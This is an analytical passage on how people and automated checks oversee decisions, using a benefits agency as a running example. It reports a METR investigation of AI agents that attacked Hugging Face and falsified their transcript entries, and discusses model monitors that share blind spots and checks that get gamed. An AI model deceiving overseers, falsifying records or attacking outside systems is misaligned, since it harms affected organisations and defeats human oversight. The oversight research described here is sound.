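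The experts relied heavily on what they already knew. One recalled research showing that such models struggle with negation. Another began with clearly positive and clearly negative sentences, found no failures, and then asked for "slightly positive" ones. A third wanted negative sentences that contained positive words. The researchers turned these strategies into templates that less experienced users could fill in.

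Industry practitioners then used the finished tool to audit two commercial products, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Microsoft's Azure sentiment classifier. They found failures in 26 topics, including some that earlier audits had rarely reported. After watching them work, the researchers concluded that the tool made good use of people's ability to form and test hypotheses. The count of 26 isn't enough to determine how many failures the same people would have found without the model, or the model without them. Both products are also long out of date, so the study is now more useful for its design than for its results.

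The benefits agency could use the same design. A caseworker who remembers confusion over students' income might ask a language model to invent fifty claims from students with part-time jobs, grants or both. The agency runs the claims through its software, and the caseworker judges the decisions. If she marks several decisions "not sure", the income rule may be unclear, and the legal officer should settle its meaning before anyone writes an automated check for it.

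These tests can reveal that a type of error exists. The agency still needs a random sample of real claims to estimate how common the error is, because the caseworker looks for difficult cases.

### Records that nobody could read in full

By 2026, investigators were delegating much of the search to models. One example is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It examines a July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

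Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Besides the messages, they had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each transcript were only one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work, to read them all.

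The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. In each search, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other instances of the model then examined the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote reports. People also read many of the messages, but mostly in the parts of transcripts that the model had selected.

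Some of this work could be checked independently. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had the model search for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. OpenAI had repeated an earlier version of this test on a larger sample. The investigators also had to reconstruct when each action took place. They tested their method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours, in a stretch with few known times.

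Other results proved wrong or incomplete on review. The model left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. When they asked it to look for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong, though it found some useful examples. A classifier mixed up two categories of message so often that the investigators merged them. An early search for deception missed a way of falsifying entries in the transcripts. Follow-up work uncovered this method, and a dedicated search then found at least 96 successful cases.

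Errors of interpretation were harder to detect than errors of fact. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an act was deceptive, and a second instance of the model, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. A reviewer can check a timestamp against a clock, but there is no external record for deciding how charitable a summary should be, so a person has to read the original passage with enough context to judge it.

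Around 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using the model to examine its own conduct. They found no specific case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. An auditor of the benefits agency would face a milder version of this problem if she used the claims software's language model to summarise the software's decisions.

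The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but they also say that they could not have carried out the investigation in the time available without the model. Both claims are plausible, and together they make this a difficult case for supportive automation. People chose the questions, tested some of the answers and put their names to the report, but they acknowledge that in practice they had to defer substantially to the model.

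The model sped up the reading, but it also gave the investigators well over a thousand pages of its own analysis to read. The analysis was often hard to follow, with the most important findings buried. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read much of the final analysis.

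## How well people judge with machine help

The benefits agency's recall estimates have so far assumed that reviewers recognise every violation they read. On that assumption, reviewers using the more sensitive checks found 900 of the month's 1,000 violations. If they recognise only 70 per cent of those 900, they find 630 and miss 270 in files they have read, in addition to the 100 that the checks miss.

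The 70 per cent is invented but realistic, since the junior reviewers of the opioid documents recognised only about two-thirds of the responsive ones.

Improving the review can therefore help more than improving the checks. Lowering the thresholds again would flag another 5,000 claims, which contain 50 violations. Reviewers would spend 1,667 hours on these claims and recognise 35 of the violations. If they instead recognised 80 per cent of the violations in the claims they already read, they would find 90 more. Whether the agency can achieve that depends on why reviewers miss violations.

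### Two errors of automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes a commission error when she confirms a flag even though the file shows the decision was lawful. She makes an omission error when she misses a violation because the check did not flag it.

Reviewers who read only flagged claims can still make omission errors. For example, if the check flags a claim because the notice went out late, the reviewer might look up the two dates, confirm the violation and close the file without noticing that the software also counted income that the law exempts.

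Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on these errors in 1999. As Skitka explains in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

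Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 per cent) of the six events it failed to report, while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65 per cent) of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen.

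Even so, the aid improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those who didn't. They got about 11 more events right when the aid was correct and about six fewer when it failed. If students behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the benefit would disappear once it failed on roughly one event in five. The agency's flags are wrong far more often than that, though reviewers who know this would presumably trust them less.

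Distrusting an aid may not be enough to prevent errors, however. The students put the aid's reliability at about 81 per cent, when it was really 94, and still made errors by following it. Those who made more errors were also more likely to believe that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map.

Asking reviewers whether they check the evidence is not conclusive either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

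These tasks only resemble compliance review. The students had to steer continuously, and a gauge stayed in the red zone for ten seconds. A reviewer has about twenty minutes and can go back to the file. She is under less pressure, but she may have to judge something harder than whether a needle is in a red zone.

### Ability and readiness

A reviewer may miss violations because she cannot tell them from lawful decisions or because she is reluctant to call anything a violation. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, separates these two causes.

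Suppose each claim gives the reviewer an impression of how strongly the evidence points to a violation. Violations give a stronger impression on average, but some lawful claims give a stronger impression than some violations. She calls a claim a violation when the impression exceeds a cut-off. Her ability is the distance between the average impression from violations and the average impression from lawful claims. Her readiness to call a claim a violation depends on where she puts the cut-off.

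If the impressions of both kinds of claim follow bell curves of the same width, the distance is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of violations she recognises, F is the share of lawful decisions she wrongly calls violations, and z converts each share into standard deviations. With H at 70 per cent and F at 5 per cent, d′ is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2.

The agency's queue contains 900 violations and 4,950 lawful claims. Recognition could rise from 70 to 85 per cent in two quite different ways:

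| Reviewers | Violations recognised | Lawful decisions called violations |
|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 630 (70%) | 248 (5%) |
| Readier to say "violation", with the same ability | 765 (85%) | 637 (13%) |
| Better at telling the claims apart | 765 (85%) | 248 (5%) |

Reviewers who become more willing to report violations, without getting better at recognising them, find 135 more real violations and wrongly condemn 389 more lawful decisions. Their total findings rise from 878 to 1,402, so a manager who counted only findings might think they had become much better at their work. To distinguish better judgment from greater willingness to report, the agency needs to know both how many real violations its reviewers find and how many lawful decisions they wrongly condemn.

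Lowering the cut-off may still be sensible. If a wrong finding only means that a second official looks at the claim, the agency might accept 389 wrong findings to catch 135 more violations. It probably wouldn't if each finding took money away from someone.

### Rare violations

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening, reports that the miss rate in that task rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of the targets when at most one picture in ten contains one.

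Experts also have trouble with rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. Radiologists, like compliance reviewers, can look at each case for as long as they choose, so rare targets are a problem even without a time limit.

People miss rare targets partly because they don't expect to find them. Someone who has just seen 200 harmless bags needs stronger evidence to flag the next one, and she stops looking sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares searches in which 10 or 50 per cent of the pictures contained a target, and puts more weight on attention. The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who is reluctant to report a problem could accept weaker evidence, but if her mind has wandered,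 she hasn't taken in the evidence, and lowering her standard would mainly produce more wrong findings.

Automatic checks reduce the problem by raising the share of violations among the claims that people review. About one claim in seven in the agency's queue is a violation, compared with one in 100 among all claims. If the agency lowered its thresholds to flag 10,850 claims, the share would fall to about one in 11, and reviewers might miss more of the violations that are already in their queue.

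The effect could be much worse in the random sample of unflagged claims, where only about one in 1,000 is a violation. If reviewers recognised only half the violations in that sample, the checks would have missed about 188 violations rather than the estimated 94.

Reviewers also easily miss violations they aren't specifically looking for. In an experiment from *How did I miss that?*, people searched simultaneously for particular objects and for anything in a broader category. When the category targets were rarer than the particular objects, people missed 37.5 per cent of the category targets and only 5 per cent of the particular objects. The reviewer who checks two dates and overlooks the exempt income has a similar task.

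Finding an object in a picture is different from applying a rule to a file. If a procedure makes the reviewer look up both dates in every claim, she should find late notices even if they are rare. Rarity probably causes more misses when she has to notice the problem herself, such as a reasons letter that explains nothing.

### Experiments on human oversight

Many laws and policies rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2022) examined 41 such documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes from earlier research that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies promise.

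In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but frequently to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. Explaining how the software reached its result didn't reliably help, and in some studies it made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one of Green's sources, though, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

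Green's evidence undermines the common practice of judging oversight by how often people disagree with a machine. Official guidance often treats people who rarely disagree as approving the machine's output without checking it, but if most of their disagreements are mistakes, disagreeing more often would make the decisions worse. The agency therefore has to find out both how often its reviewers reject a flag and whether they are right when they do.

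Much of this research, however, is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge cannot look up. A reviewer at the benefits agency can look up when a letter was posted, so Green's conclusion is probably too pessimistic for rules with fixed terms. It may fit better where the reviewer has to decide whether a delay was "undue", because nothing in the file would show that she was wrong.

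*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39).

By this demanding standard, a combination can count as a loss even when the tool helps the reviewer. If a reviewer judges 75 per cent of claims correctly, a tool 85 per cent and the two together 80 per cent, the combination is a loss because the tool does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The agency's flags are in the first group, because the check is wrong on 85 per cent of the claims it flags and a reviewer should easily do better. A language model that drafts findings could be in the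 second group if its drafts were more accurate than the reviewer's own judgements. Her corrections might then make the results worse on average.

Newer studies have not reversed the result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find new experiments and add them to a continuously updated analysis, with minimal human involvement. It estimates the loss at 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap, so this does not prove that combinations are getting worse.

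*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct discrimination. According to the European Commission, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair.

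The professionals rejected many recommendations, but they were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. An earlier summary by Gaudeul and colleagues puts the share they followed at 55 per cent. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in decisions but did not remove it. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

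They would have found it hard to do much better from single cases, because a pattern of discrimination is visible only in checks on groups.

In a University of Washington hiring experiment, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI recommendations. Their choices reflected the bias in the recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

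None of these experiments tested people who review decisions for compliance with a rule. The lending and hiring experiments come fairly close, since professionals judge files under legal constraints, but they were choosing applicants rather than deciding whether someone else's choice was lawful. Research on current tools is thin in general. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes the evidence on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as limited.

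### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment insurance system provides evidence from real cases. Its software, MiDAS, looked for claimants who had broken the rules, not for unlawful decisions by the state. But staff, much like compliance reviewers, faced the question of whether the evidence showed a violation.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how MiDAS worked. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system found that she had intentionally committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also said she hadn't meant to give false information. The finding depended on intent, which the software had no way to determine. The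 state then demanded the overpaid money and a penalty of two to four times as much. If she didn't pay, it could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

After ending automatic fraud findings in August 2015, the state reviewed 62,784 cases from the previous two years in which nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

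| Who handled the case | Fraud findings | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

A higher figure of 93 per cent still circulates, but it comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

The state did not assign cases to the investigators at random, so their cases may have been stronger from the start. The gap between 85 and 44 per cent therefore does not measure how much the investigators helped. Even with possibly stronger cases, 44 per cent of the findings they handled were overturned on review.

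The reasons for the reversals suggest why. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives them for the first 6,872 reversals of findings that staff had some part in. In 72 per cent, the state had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over every week, so someone who lost her job halfway through a quarter could appear to have worked while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. In another 15 per cent, the reviewers contacted the claimant and obtained new information.

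The investigators often worked from the same faulty rule and incomplete evidence as the computer. The court found that staff could apply the same "logic trees", which required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not answer. An investigator who followed them would repeat the computer's mistake. To correct it, she would have needed the authority to question the wage rule and the time to telephone the claimant.

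The court's account also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a person made a decision. A witness for the state said an examiner had made the fraud findings against a claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But each step in the log had the label "batch", which meant the software had changed the status automatically. The steps occurred within seconds of one another, between eight in the evening and one in the morning.

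Adding a reviewer would not have been enough either if the process had discouraged disagreement. CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the state to have examiners review the system's recommendations, but it also proposed requiring a manager's approval only when an examiner disagreed with the system. It wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. In signal detection terms, the approval rule would have made examiners more willing to say "fraud" without making them better at recognising it.

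The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced a final settlement with claimants more than eight years after the automatic findings ended. In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Chief Judge Sutton (2023) ruled for two of the agency's supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

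### Helping reviewers judge better

Telling people to be careful did little in Skitka's second experiment, which involved 144 students working alone or in pairs. One group heard that they could verify the aid's instructions, another heard that they must, and a third learned about both errors of automation bias and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

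Of these measures, only teaching students about the errors worked. Students who were taught this followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 in the group who had to verify and 3.84 in the ordinary group. But they still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the others. Adding a second person made no difference, perhaps because both people were watching the same aid. Two reviewers might do better if they read a file separately instead of looking at a flag together.

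Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that training and new procedures do not address every cause of apparent over-reliance on a tool. In Michigan, teaching investigators about automation bias would not have corrected the averaged wages.

A reviewer can record her own judgement before she learns what the machine concluded. Green cites two studies in which people used an algorithm's advice better after making a preliminary decision. He thinks the approach is promising but needs more evaluation, and neither he nor his sources tested it on compliance review.

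At the benefits agency, the reviewer already knows that a check flagged every claim in her queue. The agency could mix in unflagged claims and hide the reason for each flag until she has recorded a finding. But without knowing which rule to look at, she would have to examine the whole claim, which could take much longer than twenty minutes. Having her look up both dates before she sees the draft finding, as suggested earlier, would take less time. The agency could also compare her first and final answers to see whether the tool was correcting her mistakes or introducing new ones.

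**Planting test cases.** Airports and laboratories sometimes insert known targets so that searchers see targets more often. The evidence that this helps them find real ones is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's group tried to reduce misses, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. This suggests that searchers became more willing to report a target, but not necessarily better at telling targets from other objects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a more recent study of planted cases, calls the effect "particularly stubborn".

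Planted cases are more clearly useful for measuring performance. If the agency hid 100 known violations in the queue and reviewers recognised 70, the 95 per cent interval for their recognition rate would run from about 60 to 79 per cent. If they recognised 14 out of 20, it would run from about 46 to 88 per cent. The agency should also plant lawful claims with misleading flags, because reviewers who confirmed everything would score perfectly on the violations. The test works only if reviewers can't tell which claims are planted and the planted claims include the unusual kinds that people tend to miss.

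**Limiting workload.** *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that both experts and beginners monitor automation less carefully when several tasks compete for their attention. This is a good reason not to have reviewers answer the telephone while they read claims. The review doesn't establish how many claims a reviewer can judge well in a day, and extra time per claim may not help by itself, since slowing people's responses didn't help in Wolfe's experiments. The agency could vary the daily limit and compare how well reviewers judge planted cases.

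**Giving reasons for agreement.** If reviewers have to justify only their disagreements, agreeing is less work. The agency could remove that incentive by requiring the same short explanation for both. There is no direct evidence that this works. In the closest experiment, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but that comparison came from a later analysis of the results, and those pilots may have been more careful anyway.

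The form should therefore ask for something the reviewer has to find in the file, such as the posting date and the page where she found it. She has to open the letter log to answer that, but she can write "I agree with the flag" without checking anything. It is sensible to require as much explanation for agreeing with the machine as for disagreeing, even without good evidence that this reduces errors, because it stops the process from favouring the machine's answer.

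**Practising without the tool.** Reviewers who never examine a claim unaided may lose the ability to do so. Green cites a long-standing argument that automating part of a job can weaken people's skills and make the remaining work harder. The 2010 review found, however, that simple practice does not overcome inattention. Reading the random sample of unflagged claims would give the agency's reviewers regular practice without adding to their workload. They would need feedback from a second reader, or they could repeat the same mistakes every month.

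Incentives can also help with rare violations. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity affected detection more than reward did. At the agency, a bonus for each reported violation would be risky because it would also reward false findings. Rewarding correct answers on planted cases, both violations and lawful decisions, would be safer.

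### Testing whether oversight works

An organisation that must provide human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI law must also show that the oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain why this is difficult in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor can use a checklist, which is easy to apply but may reveal little about how people perform, or run an experiment, which measures performance but takes time and expertise.

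A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button, whether overseers have had training, and whether someone has told them about automation bias. The answers can be misleading. In Skitka's second experiment, an auditor could have ticked "instructed to verify every output" for the students who had to verify, but those students still followed more than half of the machine's wrong instructions.

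Researchers could test overseers by having them work with the system for a set period and measuring whether they notice its errors and override the right outputs. Langer and colleagues point out that the result may not apply in another setting, and that the organisation may have to repeat the test when the software or staff change. Experts also do not always agree on what counts as an error. They can agree that a notice was late, but they may define fairness in incompatible ways, so no single score can measure how well overseers detect unfair decisions.

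Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had already done as the best available option. They suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear answer.

The benefits agency could keep the cost down by using its planted claims as a continuous test. If the recognition rate dropped after a software update, a manager could look for the cause without commissioning a new study. But Article 14 sets no minimum rate, so if the reviewers recognise 70 per cent of the planted violations, the agency still has to decide whether that is good enough for the people whose payments depend on it.

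## How the checking tool fails, and how to check it

The benefits agency can test its reviewers by planting known violations in their queue. It also has to test the automatic checks that fill the queue, because reviewers rarely see the violations that a check wrongly passes. A check may work from incomplete records, or miss the same violations as the second check that should catch its mistakes. People may learn to pass it without following the rule, and the check may go out of date.

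### Incomplete records

Suppose a claimant's payslip lists wages and a disability allowance, and the law exempts the allowance. A caseworker types the total into the income field, and the software refuses the claim because the total is above the limit. The check compares the refusal with the income field, finds that they agree and passes the decision. No log entry is missing, but the log has no field for the type of income, so the check cannot detect the mistake.

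Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, set out what an organisation should record to make its decisions open to review. They start from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision, not whether the outcome was right. A court may ask, for example, whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. To answer that about software, an investigator needs records from four stages, two of which come before the first decision:

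| Stage | What to record | What the agency could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, contracts, impact assessments | Whether anyone considered exempt income |
| Model building | Origin of the data, choices made in preparing it, test results | Whether the test data included claimants with allowances |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, software version, manual entries, what staff saw on screen | Who typed the total, and from which document |
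| Investigation | Audits, findings, repairs, disclosures | Whether someone had reported the problem before |

Cobbe and colleagues stress that records of decision-making must show what happens in practice, because it often differs from the written procedure. The agency's manual may require a second caseworker to confirm every income figure, but only a log of who confirmed which figure, and when, can show whether anyone did.

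Partial records can also mislead an investigator. If the agency logs every calculation but nothing about data entry, someone investigating wrongful refusals will probably start with the calculations. Cobbe and colleagues think such gaps often arise because staff don't realise that the human parts of the process matter.

If the agency recorded everything, investigators might not find the useful entries, and a leak could expose claimants' private lives. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. For the income field, the agency could keep a link to the payslip and the name of the caseworker who read it, without also recording her screen.

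Marino and Lane want the Inspector in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* to have information that is comprehensive, current and attestable, which means that someone can verify what outside suppliers provide. An Inspector that lacks a relevant fact may pass a system that breaks the law, an error they call a "false positive".

A tool may also give an answer when the document it needs is missing. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 language models 305 multiple-choice questions and told them to select an option for each. Two questions depended on an administrative resolution that the models had not received. No model got the first right, and only one got the second right. A compliance tool therefore needs a "no evidence" answer, like the one suggested earlier for gaps in the log.

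The agency can find gaps in its records by comparing them with a system it maintains separately. If the payment system shows 10,400 refusals in a month and the decision log shows 10,000, the checks never tested 400 refusals. Staff should also trace some cases in both directions. They would find the exempt allowance by following entries in the income field back to the payslips, and unrecorded events by following payslips, complaints and returned letters forward to the log.

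### Shared blind spots

A second check can catch violations that the first one misses. If each check misses 10 per cent of violations and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 per cent of violations. But a violation that is hard for one check to detect may also be hard for the other, so the combined miss rate may be higher than 1 per cent.

If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

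P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

With both miss rates at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent. For 1,000 violations, different correlations would give these results:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both checks | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18% |
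| 1 | 100 | 0% |

Improving both checks doesn't solve the problem if the correlation between their misses stays the same. If each check missed only 1 per cent of violations and the correlation were still 0.5, the second would catch only about half of the violations the first missed.

The agency can measure the correlation by running both checks on violations it already knows about. Suppose each check misses 20 out of 200. If their misses were independent, about two violations would escape both. If 11 do, the correlation is about 0.5.

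There is now strong evidence that language models share errors. Researchers usually compare the models' mistakes, because overall agreement is misleading. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected from random choice.

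Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

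Adding more similar models cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On another set of questions, the majority vote was right 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.2 per cent for the best model.

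Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. Some sentences were ambiguous enough to divide them, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But how much people disagreed about each question explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.68). They made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Using models from different companies offered little protection, since they shared about as many errors as several models from Google did.

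This fits an earlier finding in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The cause is unclear. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible explanation, a common training method that rewards preferred answers, but it slightly reduced the correlation between mistakes in smaller models.

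The correlation also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. None of these figures can be used directly in the formula for two compliance checks, because they cover all errors on other tasks, not just missed violations.

The Colombian study is the closest to compliance work. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, an average of 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, well below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the agency would not know which one. If it sent every disagreement to a person, about two-thirds of the questions would need human review.

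The agency's claims software and its check are particularly at risk of sharing errors if both use language models. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found a related bias towards models that resemble the judge. For example, one Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 per cent of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had done better on a version of the test with known answers.

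Combining different kinds of model can reduce the overlap in their errors, but this is useful only if the added models are accurate enough. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved without the weaker models.

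The agency could make its checks more independent by using different evidence for each. To find late notices, one check could compare dates in the agency's letter log and another could use the postal company's collection records. If both checks used the letter log, they would repeat its mistakes, even if one were a simple program and the other a language model. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged claims can reveal violations that both checks miss, provided the reviewers don't miss them for the same reason.

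### Adapting to the check

Some diesel cars contained a defeat device, software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted far more pollution than the law allowed. The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly, but the result did not represent ordinary driving. Researchers found the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

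A compliance check can lose its value when staff have a target to meet, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose an agency sets each team a target for sending letters that explain refusals within fourteen days. A busy team starts sending a standard letter that says only "you do not qualify". The share of refusals that pass the check rises from 90 to 99 per cent, but reviewers who read a random sample of letters find that the share giving adequate reasons has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent. A manager who saw only the first figure would think compliance had improved.

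Repeated testing can also produce a pass by chance. Suppose an unlawful version of the claims software has a 10 per cent chance of passing a check. If developers try 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Similar versions would usually fail together, so the real figure might be lower. But developers who keep changing the software until it passes are selecting versions that the check is bad at judging, even if they believe each change is a genuine fix.

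Marino and Lane's proposed repair loop has this weakness, because the Mechanic keeps changing a system until the Inspector finds no defect. A defect that the Inspector cannot detect will survive every round, and the Mechanic might introduce new ones. Marino and Lane call for testing a Mechanic with a separate, more mature Inspector, so that an immature one doesn't approve inadequate repairs. That helps only if the second Inspector can detect defects that the first one misses.

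The agency should publish the rules it enforces, but it can keep its test cases private and replace them regularly. It should record every attempt to pass a check, including failures, and reserve some cases for a final test that developers cannot repeat. It should also check results in practice, for example by reading real letters or asking claimants whether they understood why the agency refused them. If the official pass rate rises but these results don't improve, someone may have adapted to the check.

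### Ageing

A check's recall can fall when the mix of cases changes, even if nobody changes the check. Suppose it finds 90 per cent of income violations among employees but only 40 per cent among self-employed people, whose earnings are harder to trace. When self-employed claimants account for 10 per cent of the violations, overall recall is 85 per cent. If their share rises to 30 per cent, recall falls to 75 per cent.

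The law can also change. In the Colombian study, only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling on job protection. Manrique and colleagues think the ruling was too recent for the models' training data. They had prevented the models from searching for current sources, so a tool with access to an up-to-date legal database might do better. But the agency would still need to know when the database was last updated.

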